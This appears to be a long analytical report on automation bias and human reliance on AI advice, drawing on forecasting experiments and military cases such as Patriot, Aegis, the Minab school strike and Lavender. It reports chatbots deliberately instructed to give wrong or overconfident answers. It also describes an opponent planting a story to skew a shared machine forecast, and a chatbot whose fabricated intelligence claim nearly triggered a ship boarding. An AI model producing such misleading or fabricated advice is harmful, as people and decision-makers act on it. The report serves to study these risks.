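Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article about military AI, cites Shaw and Nave's experiments at the Wharton School, which had nothing to do with war. People in the experiments followed a wrong AI assistant about three quarters of the time. The article also reports that a 30-second time limit roughly tripled the odds that they would follow it rather than override it.

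Participants solved seven short problems in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o as often as they liked. The chatbot had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

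The first experiment compared 238 people who could use the chatbot with 121 who could not.

| | Problems solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot set to give the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot set to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

People with access consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Across all three experiments, with 1,372 participants, people followed wrong answers 73.2% of the time, or about three quarters.

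That figure overstates how much harm the chatbot did. It covers only problems where people chose to ask for help, possibly because they were stuck. The chatbot's wrong answers were also ones people tend to reach on their own, so some participants would have made the same mistake without it. Across all problems where the chatbot was set to be wrong, accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points. Across all problems, including those where it was right, people with the chatbot solved about 51%, more than people without it.

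It is also hard to call most of these people irrational. Nobody told them that the chatbot was wrong half the time, and they had good reason to expect it to do better. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary for managers, accepts that deferring to a machine can be entirely rational when the machine is more accurate. The effect on people's confidence is more worrying. Those with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, against 65% for those without it, and people who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

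### What the time limit did

Shaw and Nave tested time pressure in their second experiment, with 485 people. The 30-second limit hardly changed how often people followed wrong advice, which was 74.6% of the time without the limit and 72.3% with it. The claim that the limit tripled the odds is based on a different measure, so these percentages don't necessarily contradict it.

The tripling comes from an analysis that pooled all three experiments and compared people who followed the wrong answer with people who overrode it and solved the problem. The analysis leaves out people who rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one. Shaw and Nave's figures imply roughly the following shares of cases in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong.

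| | Usual conditions | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong answer | 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | 18% | 6% |
| Rejected it and still answered wrongly | 6% | 14% |

The ratio of followers to successful overriders roughly triples, from about 4 to 1 to about 13 to 1. But most of the change is among people who did not follow the chatbot. With only 30 seconds, they could still distrust its answer but often could not find a better one. Shaw and Nave estimate an odds ratio of 3.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a very large one.

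So more scepticism would not be enough for the duty officer. If she has only a few minutes and no other evidence, doubting the forecast leaves her with her first impression, which may be no better than the forecast.

The third experiment shows that people can become more selective. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people without rewards or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had not just become more suspicious. Because the experiment combined rewards with feedback, we can't tell which helped. These participants also got feedback on every answer, which the missile-warning officer does not.

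Attitudes to AI mattered much more here than in the aircraft task. When the chatbot was wrong, each one-standard-deviation increase in a person's trust in AI more than quadrupled the odds of following it rather than successfully overriding it. People who enjoyed demanding thought or scored higher on a short intelligence test were more likely to override it successfully. Attitudes may have mattered more partly because people had to choose how much to involve the chatbot, whereas the aircraft adviser appeared whether they wanted it or not.

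### Verdicts, random errors and a real opponent

Most of these advisers gave a verdict, such as "enemy aircraft" or "5 cents", so a weight of advice cannot be calculated from the results. Only the nuclear-warning experiment provided a probability, which came with a recommendation. Researchers have had to study numerical forecasts separately.

The errors were also far more common than they would be in a system an armed force would choose to use. About half the advice in the aircraft task and about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. Someone who sees an error once a year gets much less practice at catching one, so the cadets' low rate of following wrong advice might not last through years of working with a reliable system.

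None of the experiments had an opponent who could respond to what participants did. The researchers chose the wrong answers at random or fixed them in advance, but an opponent would target the cases that people find hardest to check. In Horowitz and Kahn's data, people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by three or four percentage points. An enemy who hid the distinguishing features of his aircraft could mislead the algorithm and also make its error harder for the operator to notice.

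An opponent could also exploit how people react to the machine's mistakes. In the nuclear-warning experiment, seeing one obvious mistake seemed to protect people because the next alarm was also false. If the opponent can provoke a false alarm, he could do so shortly before a real attack, and the officers who had learned most from the false alarm might then be the least likely to act on the real warning.

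## What human forecasters do with a machine's probability

People can move their own estimate part of the way towards a machine's probability, which they can't do with a verdict such as "enemy aircraft". IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, studied what people do with a machine's probabilities in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which tested whether people and machines together could forecast world events better than people alone.

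### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

The competition's second round ran from April to November 2019 and had 398 questions on subjects such as battle deaths, elections, flu cases and oil prices. Each question had two to five possible answers, and forecasters gave a probability for each. Questions stayed open for 87 days on average, and forecasters could revise their probabilities at any time.

Benjamin and colleagues built one of the competing systems, called SAGE. Its 547 forecasters were online workers whom a third party had recruited. They earned $20 a week for at least five forecasts, and Benjamin and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups:

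- The data group (190 people) saw news articles and charts of past values.
- The models group (158 people) also saw a forecast from ARIMA, a statistical method that projects a series of past values forward.
- The adjustable group (199 people) could also change the model or correct its forecast.

Charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 of the questions. IARPA's evaluators ran a control group of 538 people on a different platform, with no charts or models.

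The competition compared combined forecasts, each merging many people's answers into one. SAGE's best official method had a Brier score of 0.3065, about 10% better than the best control method's 0.3398 (lower is better, on the scale from 0 to 2). However, SAGE's method also used the control group's forecasts, so it drew on about twice as many people as the control method.

### Where the gain came from

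Benjamin and colleagues later rebuilt the winning method one part at a time to see what each part added.

| Method | Improvement on the best control score | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE's way of combining forecasts, applied to the control group alone | 0.010 | 31% |
| The same, with SAGE's 547 forecasters added | 0.032 | 97% |
| The same, with the machine models' own forecasts added | 0.033 | 100% |

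When combining forecasts, SAGE gave more weight to recent ones and to people who had been accurate, had revised often in small steps or had written detailed reasons. It also made the combined forecast slightly more extreme. This can help because several people who each say 70% for different reasons may together have enough evidence for 80%. The control method's adjustment had been too large, especially early in the season.

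Adding SAGE's forecasters produced the largest gain, but the table can't show how much of that gain came from the model forecasts many of them had seen. Adding them also increased the number of forecasters, all of them had charts, and some had received training.

Another analysis looked only at questions that the strongest model covered. The combined forecasts of people who could see model forecasts had Brier scores 6% better than those of people who could not. Adding the models' own forecasts at the last stage improved scores by another 2–3%. None of these effects was statistically significant on its own.

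The winning method counted one model as eight forecasters of average skill on questions with a time series, and as four on other questions, where the models were cruder. The model therefore had more weight when fewer people had answered. On a time-series question, it received 25% of the weight (8/32) if 24 average people had answered, and 80% (8/10) if only two had. When Benjamin and colleagues deleted forecasters at random, the combined forecasts lost less accuracy if they included the models. An agency with more questions than analysts might benefit more from this resilience than from the small average improvement in accuracy.

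### Who benefited from seeing a model

Benjamin and colleagues also scored people individually, adjusting for the difficulty of each question so that 0 is average and lower is better.

| Group | Median score | Score at the edge of the best quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Data | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Models | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Adjustable | −0.196 | −0.508 |

Researchers concluded that seeing model forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. The advantage was largest on questions with charts, where skilled forecasters who saw model forecasts scored −0.618, against −0.545 for the control group (lower is better).

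This conclusion is plausible but uncertain. "Skilled" here seems to mean people who scored well in the competition, and scores were more spread out in the models group than in the control group. A wider spread would make the best people look better and the worst look worse, even if skilled people benefited no more than others from the models. The control group also used a different platform, which may explain why its median was the best of the four. Comparing the data and models groups is fairer because the researchers randomly assigned people to them. The models group did slightly better than the data group at both points in the table.

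The adjustable group was meant to test earlier findings that people accept imperfect algorithms more readily when they can modify them. But people hardly ever used the controls, so the competition provides little evidence either way.

Forecasters could have gained a lot from knowing when to follow the models. On 153 questions that allowed a direct comparison, two simple models beat the average person but did slightly worse than the best combination of human forecasts. Models and people also tended to do well on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores.

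The researchers tried to predict which questions suited the models and mostly failed. Late in the competition, they trained a program to pick out the model forecasts that would beat the human combination. Given one forecast that did and one that didn't, it would have ranked them correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored higher on the same measure (69%) at spotting forecasts that were worse than giving every answer the same probability. There is little reason to expect someone looking at a chart to do much better than a program with the whole record. The main cause of bad model forecasts was bad data, such as past figures that the source had since revised.

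*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) later used 1,055 of the competition's forecasts to test a rule for combining human and machine judgements.

### Teaching people how far to trust a model

SAGE's designers worried that people would trust the models too much or too little, so they wrote a half-hour cartoon course. It taught people to reason about probabilities, briefly explained how each model worked and discussed how to combine a model's forecast with their own knowledge. The designers randomly assigned people to this course or to popular articles about forecasting that contained no advice on accuracy.

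People who took the course were 0.56 standard deviations more accurate afterwards than people who did not, and they had not been more accurate beforehand. An animated version worked better than a static one. This is a good result for a half-hour course, but the researchers measured accuracy, not reliance on the models. The lessons on probability might have produced the whole improvement without changing how anyone used the models.

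### How far a machine forecast moved people

*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) measured reliance in an earlier round of the competition. Unpaid volunteers saw either a chart of past values or the same chart with an ARIMA forecast drawn on it.

Nobody gave a forecast before seeing the machine's, so the researchers could not calculate anyone's weight of advice directly. Instead, they used the group without the machine to estimate what the other group would otherwise have said, and found the weight that best explained the difference:

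forecast = α × own belief + (1 − α) × machine forecast.

The average α was 0.86, so people gave the machine's forecast a weight of only 14%. If a group's average would have been 20% without the machine, and the machine's forecast was 80%, this weight would raise the group's average to about 28%. The duty officer who went from 20% to 65% after seeing the same forecast moved more than five times as far.

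A second measurement supports the estimate. If everyone gives the machine the same weight, their forecasts should also move closer together, and the variance should shrink by a factor of α². The variance was 0.073 without the machine and 0.052 with it, which implies an α of about 0.84. (The paper seems to have swapped the labels on these two figures.) But neither measurement shows whether people distrusted the machine, were sure of themselves, or never looked at the green line on the chart.

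People relied on the machine slightly more when it was more helpful, which Abeliuk and colleagues measured by the share of people without it who did worse than it did. When this share rose by one standard deviation, skilled forecasters gave the machine about 4.6 percentage points more weight. Less skilled forecasters gave it 1.5 points more, which could easily be chance. The researchers measured skill on a separate set of 126 questions, which makes this finding more convincing than the similar one from 2019.

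How much weight people gave the machine's forecast depended more on whether it agreed with them than on whether it was helpful. They gave it about 6 points more weight when it was more confident than they were in the answer they already favoured, and this effect was stronger among less skilled forecasters. People also gave a little more weight to models that had done well on earlier questions. Together, these factors explained less than a fifth of the variation in weights.

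It is unclear whether people relied more on the machine when questions were hard. Abeliuk and colleagues found that they relied on it slightly less, but *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) found that people relied more on algorithms as tasks got harder. The two studies made different comparisons. Bogert and colleagues compared reliance on an algorithm with reliance on other people, while Abeliuk and colleagues compared it with people's confidence in themselves. Someone facing a hard question might prefer an algorithm to a crowd and still trust her own research most.

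When Abeliuk and colleagues simulated giving the machine more than 14% weight, the losses on questions where it was poor outweighed the gains where it was good, even though the machine was about as accurate overall as the people using it. Simply telling people to trust the machine more would therefore have been bad advice. Accuracy did improve in the simulation when people became better at recognising when the machine would help.

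### Language-model assistants

Unlike a fixed chart, a language model can answer questions about its forecast and argue for it. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested this with 991 people in November 2023. Participants forecast quantities, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December, instead of probabilities.

Each person could consult one of three assistants:

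- The good assistant was GPT-4-Turbo, with instructions to reason like a superforecaster.
- The poor assistant was the same model, with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates.
- The control assistant was a much weaker model, with instructions not to forecast at all.

When the researchers asked both GPT-4-Turbo assistants the six questions directly, the poor one overestimated every answer. It overestimated the number of migrants by a factor of nearly six, while the good one overestimated it by 20%. Yet people with the poor assistant had average errors 28% smaller than the control group's, and people with the good one had errors 24% smaller.

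Much of this odd result comes from one question, about the computing power of the bitcoin network. That figure is enormous, and some people probably confused it with the price of a bitcoin, so the poor assistant's habit of giving high numbers happened to help. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%. The researchers decided to drop the question only after seeing the data, so these figures need confirmation.

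Even so, it is surprising that such a bad assistant helped at all. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that talking about numbers made people think harder. The assistant may also have given them a rough idea of the size of quantities they knew nothing about. The experiment can't show that either assistant was better than none, because every participant had one. Unlike the 2019 competition, it found no difference in benefit between more and less skilled people, although its measure of skill was short and crude.

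The trial is mainly of historical interest because GPT-4-Turbo had no internet access, while the system that Alur and colleagues tested searches the news and forecasts about as well as superforecasters. With a much stronger assistant, the more important question is what the person adds. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting to chess, where people could improve on programs' play for only about a decade before the programs became too strong.

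A newer experiment, reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, found much heavier reliance than Abeliuk and colleagues did. People who saw a recommendation from an "enterprise" AI gave it a fitted weight of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.79). When they also saw a recommendation from a "personal" AI, the fitted weights on the two were 0.37 and 0.28, which add up to the same 0.65. People seem to have shifted weight from the first AI to the second without relying less on their own judgement.

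Familiarity with AI or the design of the experiments might explain the difference between 14% and 65%. In the newer experiment, people gave a forecast, saw one or two recommendations and answered again. In the competition, they had weeks to do research, and the machine's forecast was one line on a chart. People in the newer experiment did not seem to defer especially to machines. By the usual weight-of-advice measure, they gave the personal AI's advice a weight of 0.41 and a human expert's 0.44.

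### Do different models make the same errors?

An analyst who doubts one model's forecast may ask another, but that helps only if the second model tends to be wrong on different questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested this by giving 568 resolved Metaculus questions to models from three companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Spiro measured a model's error on each question as its probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.78 after he removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the standard formula, averaging three forecasters with that correlation reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent ones, though Spiro gives 1.3. He concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

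The correlation is a much weaker argument for this than it looks, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose one forecaster says 40% on every question and another says 60%. Their errors are perfectly correlated, since both change only when the outcome does. Even good forecasters with separate evidence would have highly correlated errors. Suppose two calibrated forecasters have the same Brier score, their evidence is unrelated once the outcome is known, and the event happens 30% of the time. The correlation between their errors then equals their Brier score divided by 0.21. With a Brier score of 0.16, about the same as Claude's, the correlation would be 0.76.

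Spiro compares his figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research, but the comparison is fair only if the earlier studies used the same calculation and similar questions. A better test would compare the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is stronger evidence of a shared fault and an error that asking a second model would not have corrected.

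A model can also make the same errors as the person consulting it. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study someone who knows how accurate she is but is unsure how accurate the machine is. They ask when she can find a rule for using its forecasts that is guaranteed to do better than ignoring them. If her errors and the machine's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, she can find one by assuming only that the machine's forecasts have some minimum connection to the truth.

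If a forecaster's errors tend to go in the same direction as the machine's, she can be sure of gaining from the machine only if the covariance between their errors is small enough. It must be smaller than the machine's guaranteed minimum covariance with the truth, multiplied by the share of the variation in her own forecasts that is noise. If that minimum is 0.2 and half the variation in her forecasts is noise, the covariance between the errors must be below 0.1. If she is an expert and only a tenth is noise, it must be below 0.02. Without a guaranteed minimum, she may still gain from the machine, but she can't be sure until she has seen enough outcomes.

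Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated on forecasting and social-science benchmarks. Telling the model to concentrate on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. The simple statistical models of 2019 were crude, but they may have had an advantage here because they did not take news as input and so could not repeat mistakes that were common in it.

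### Have models' errors passed into human forecasts?

Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had begun to copy language models. He took 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and compared the crowd's forecasts before 1 November with those after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved somewhat towards the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20). But it had also moved towards the truth, so the shift may have come from following the news rather than from copying the models.

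After Spiro accounted for the movement towards the truth, the models' remaining influence was too small to distinguish from zero. For every 10 points between the crowd's old forecast and the models' answer, the crowd moved an extra 0.23 points towards the models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.27 to 0.73. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out a small influence. A large influence is unlikely for that crowd at that time, since even the upper limit corresponds to a weight of about 7% on the models' answer.

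The timing limits what we can conclude about the present. The second forecast often came only a few months after ChatGPT's release, and Spiro represented ChatGPT's influence with models that did not exist at the time. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy language models, since the crowd's Brier score on the full set of questions was 0.084 and the best of the three models scored 0.161 (lower is better).

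In a third test, Spiro compared the errors of people and models by topic. Before ChatGPT, the crowd overestimated most on the same topics as the models, such as technology. He suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, an analyst may take a model's agreement as confirmation when both are making the same mistake. But this is weak evidence, because the comparison covers only five topics and the similarity disappeared in later questions.

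### When many analysts consult the same system

A forecast can make individual analysts more accurate on average and still make their combined judgement worse, as seems to have happened with the deliberately poor assistant. Without the bitcoin question, people who used it had an average error of 0.47, compared with 0.67 in the control group. But the median of their answers had an error of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the control group's median. People in the control group probably made large mistakes in different directions, which cancelled out when their answers were combined. The poor assistant's answers were always too high, so combining its users' answers did not remove the mistakes it caused.

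*Operational Collective Intelligence of Humans and Machines* (Gurney, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar result from a study of corporate earnings. People who had access to public information gave too little weight to what they alone knew. Their individual estimates became more accurate, but the crowd's became less so.

Suppose 25 analysts estimate the probability of an attack. Each analyst is typically wrong by 20 percentage points and a machine by 10, and all their errors are independent. The table shows what happens when every analyst gives the machine the same weight and their superior averages the answers.

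| Weight on the machine | Typical error of one analyst | Typical error of the average | Spread of the analysts' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| 14% | 17.3 | 3.7 | 17.2 |
| 65% | 9.6 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| 80% | 8.9 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

Each analyst does best by giving the machine's forecast a weight of 80%, but the average of their forecasts is most accurate when each gives it about 14%. (The match with the weight that Abeliuk and colleagues found is a coincidence.) At 80%, the superior receives 25 forecasts that are all close to the machine's, and averaging can't remove the error they share.

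The best weight for the group to give the machine depends on how much information it adds. In this example the machine is worth four analysts, because its squared error is a quarter of theirs, so its weight should be 4/29, or about 14%. SAGE's winning method similarly counted a model as four or eight people. If analysts have already adjusted their forecasts towards the machine's, a superior who adds the machine's forecast to the average counts it twice.

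Real analysts read many of the same reports, so their errors are partly shared even without a machine. The average of 25 analysts' forecasts would therefore start out less accurate, and a shared machine forecast would reduce its accuracy by less. An analyst who has to decide alone isn't contributing to an average, and should give the machine's forecast as much weight as its accuracy warrants.

An opponent gains most when everyone relies on the same system. Suppose he plants a story that raises the machine's forecast by 40 points. If the analysts give the machine a weight of 14%, their average rises by about 6 points. If they give it 65%, the average rises by 26 points. Consulting different companies' models may not prevent this if all of them find the same story. The problem also becomes harder to notice as the analysts rely more on the machine, because their answers move closer together,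 as the last column of the table shows. A superior who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy will therefore be most confident when the planted story has done the most damage.

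## Cases from air defence, nuclear warning, targeting and intelligence

Governments often respond to worries about machine errors by promising that a person will approve every grave decision. In 2024, for example, the United States and China jointly stated that AI systems should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, doubts that a person's approval is enough, as did the witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Real incidents offer a way to test the promise, although many details are secret or disputed.

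### The argument from human approval

According to this argument, a machine will sometimes be wrong, but a person who has to approve its output will catch the serious errors. That depends on four premises:

- The person has time to check the output before she must act.
- She has independent information, which means evidence that doesn't share the machine's mistake.
- She can recognise an error when the evidence points to one.
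- She is free to refuse, in practice as well as on paper.

The person catches a machine error only if all four premises hold at once. If each holds in 80% of the cases where the machine is wrong, independently of the others, she catches 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the errors. If the premises tend to fail together, because there is no time for any kind of check, she catches more than 41%, but never more than 80%.

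Human approval can also create errors. Suppose a machine misidentifies 10 of 10,000 aircraft, and an operator has to confirm every identification. She corrects eight of the ten but misreads 20 aircraft that the machine got right, so there are 22 errors instead of 10.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Supporters of human approval usually think of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed the false alarm of 1983. Keating writes that Petrov took a risk by not alerting his superiors, and that some people credit him with saving the world.

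Petrov evidently had enough time to decide and enough freedom to keep the alarm to himself. It is harder to say whether he could tell false alarms from real ones, because an officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right that night.

Nuclear attacks are so rare that someone in his position could have had good grounds for doubt without a second sensor. An officer can know this base rate even if the system doesn't use it. If an attack comes on one day in a million, and the system detects every attack but gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 10,000, the chance of an attack after an alarm is about 1%.

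But the same reasoning would lead him to doubt the alarm on the day of a real attack. A 1% chance is far too low to justify retaliation, but it might be high enough to justify waking a superior who would be equally cautious. If the superior was likely to accept the alarm without question, keeping quiet was safer. The right threshold for passing on a warning therefore depends on what the next person will do with it.

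### Two ways to run automated air defence

The US Army and Navy have long operated similar air-defence systems under very different rules. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. In either system, a person can identify each radar track or let the computer do it. The computer can also pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire by itself unless a person stops it.

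| | Army's Patriot | Navy's Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, even when the system could do it alone |
| Training | Critics said it stressed rote drills over judgement | Sailors learn that the identification equipment may malfunction |
| Worst known failure | Misidentified coalition aircraft in 2003, with three deaths | Shot down an airliner in 1988, with nearly 300 deaths |

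The Army preferred automatic operation because it is quicker, and ballistic missiles leave a crew very little time to decide. Crews also had grounds to trust Patriot because it had done well in the Gulf War of 1991.

In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot systems misclassified coalition aircraft in two engagements, killing three people. In a third friendly-fire incident, a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile system. In some of these incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, which required human approval, but a person approved the engagement of a wrongly identified track.

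In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found a chain of human and machine failures, and partly blamed the system's displays, software, protocols and operating philosophy. Kahn and colleagues add that doctrine, training and past success had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. Crews in semi-automatic mode could refuse to fire, but they had little time and little practice in spotting errors.

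The record from 1991 may also have been a poor guide to 2003, even if the system was equally accurate in both wars. Suppose the system labels every enemy missile as hostile, along with one in 1,000 friendly aircraft. A "hostile" label is then right 99% of the time if ten friendly aircraft fly past for each enemy missile, but only half the time if 1,000 do. A crew that learned to trust the label in the first case would shoot down friendly aircraft in the second.

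The Navy's preference for human judgement did not prevent a disaster either. In 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, the USS *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian fighter and shot it down. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and its crew had received warnings of an assault that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*.

According to Kahn and colleagues, later analysis found that Aegis had worked correctly and had identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, while the crew reported a military aircraft descending. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of bias against automation. On that reading, the crew overrode a machine that was right, which is the opposite of what happened in the Patriot deaths.

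Their evidence supports a weaker claim. They write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information, which is different from seeing a correct reading and rejecting it. Telling the crew to trust Aegis more might have helped if they had rejected the reading, but would have done little if they had missed it, because they may have believed they were following the system. "Identified" is also ambiguous, because Aegis can assign an identity automatically or leave that to sailors, who judge from a track's speed, location, radio replies and emissions. The crew would have overruled the computer only if it had labelled the aircraft civilian. Otherwise they drew the wrong conclusion from correct data.

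A single misreading could have been enough to change the crew's judgement of whether the aircraft was attacking. Suppose the warnings led them to think that an attacker and an airliner were equally likely. Suppose also that an airliner is ten times as likely as an attacker to be climbing, and an attacker is ten times as likely as an airliner to be descending. If the crew correctly read that the aircraft is climbing, the chance that it is an attacker is 9%. If they misread it as descending, they would put the chance at 91%. The warnings were a good reason to start from a higher probability of attack, but they may also have made the crew more likely to misread the screen.

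The two services' records can't show which approach is safer. Patriot crews often face faster threats, and a fair comparison would need the number of engagements and the number of aircraft each system correctly left alone. CSET's evidence for the Navy's attitude also comes partly from a 1991 training manual, which may reflect lessons from the shootdown. Even under that manual, sailors must assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they can't get the correct electronic reply, so they are applying a fixed threshold, much as a computer would, rather than using their own judgement.

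### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. The article carries a Bloomberg investigation in which unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry described four problems: outdated intelligence, too much reliance on artificial intelligence, cuts to the teams that protect civilians, and a rushed schedule.

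The data were years out of date. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the US military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the database used for targeting. None of these failures required a machine error, and they are the best-supported part of the story because outsiders can check the satellite images.

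Staff then put the site into Maven, the targeting system made by Palantir, along with other possible targets, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. The Revolutionary Guard's naval division was high on the planners' list, so even a program that ranked targets perfectly might have recommended a site labelled as belonging to it. The recommendation doesn't show that Maven misread an image or chose the school by itself.

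Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements could be true even if the software contributed to the mistake. The officials said some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. If Maven did not check for these problems, it would give no warning whether or not a record had them. The absence of a warning would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it would be no evidence that the record was sound. Staff who took it as reassurance would have been making an error of omission, a kind of automation bias that the aircraft-identification experiments could not measure. Palantir has since added a check of the underlying intelligence.

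Human review had several stages. The whole process, which the military calls the "kill chain", has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. How much protection these reviewers provide depends on how many of them have separate evidence. Five reviewers who each independently catch half of all errors will miss only one error in 32, but if all five rely on the same database entry, they will all approve any error it contains.

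A civilian-harm team might have supplied the separate evidence, because such teams map the civilians and civilian buildings around a target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of these units, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody on that team reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether it would have raised doubts about the site.

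Planners also had little time. The administration wanted an overwhelming assault that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven reduced much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Planners could have used the time saved to review the targets, but the order for a rapid assault gave them a reason not to.

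Few official findings on the Iran school strike are public. In March, ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), citing The New York Times, reported that a preliminary inquiry had traced the target coordinates to outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data and that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility. But the Los Angeles Times wrote in September that the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. By then the full inquiry had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials meant to withhold the findings until after the elections, while the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian site relaying The Atlantic, reported that the government had still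 not given the causes of the strike.

The Hindustan Times article *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. They also concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. Their report is not binding, and it addresses legal responsibility more than software's role.

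There is strong evidence that the record was stale, but the evidence that staff relied too much on Maven comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished inquiry. It is not known whether the strike would have happened without Maven, since planners working by hand would have started from the same wrong record. They might have taken long enough to notice the football pitch, or they might have approved the strike as well.

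### Two accounts of Lavender

People disagree about whether there was any real human check on machine targeting in Gaza. The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that, early in the war, military personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system designed to identify Hamas targets. According to Keating's summary of the report, they did so despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

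The Israeli military gave a different account when the report appeared in 2024. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it had cleared for attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. On that account, the reviewers had to judge each target using evidence of their own.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a rule can require an independent examination that people in a hurry don't carry out. Records of how often analysts rejected a target would help settle the question. If 100 of every 1,000 nominations were wrong and analysts rejected only five of the 1,000, they caught at most 5% of the errors. A high rejection rate would be less conclusive, because the rejected nominations might have been correct.

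### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false claim from a chatbot nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, according to Lillis and Cohen's September 2026 CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had intelligence on the ship's manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it, and the chatbot combined open sources with secret intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, the analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the claim more closely.

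The second use of AI added no evidence about the cargo, but it made the claim look like any other finding. Readers of an intelligence report reasonably assume that someone has weighed the sources. They would probably have been more sceptical of a chatbot's answer about a manifest. The officials who planned the boarding were in effect approving a machine's classification, perhaps without knowing it.

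Such cargo is rare, which was another reason for doubt, as with the Soviet alarm. Intelligence officers may already have had reasons to watch this ship, which would make the claim more plausible, but it still needed support from a source other than the chatbot.

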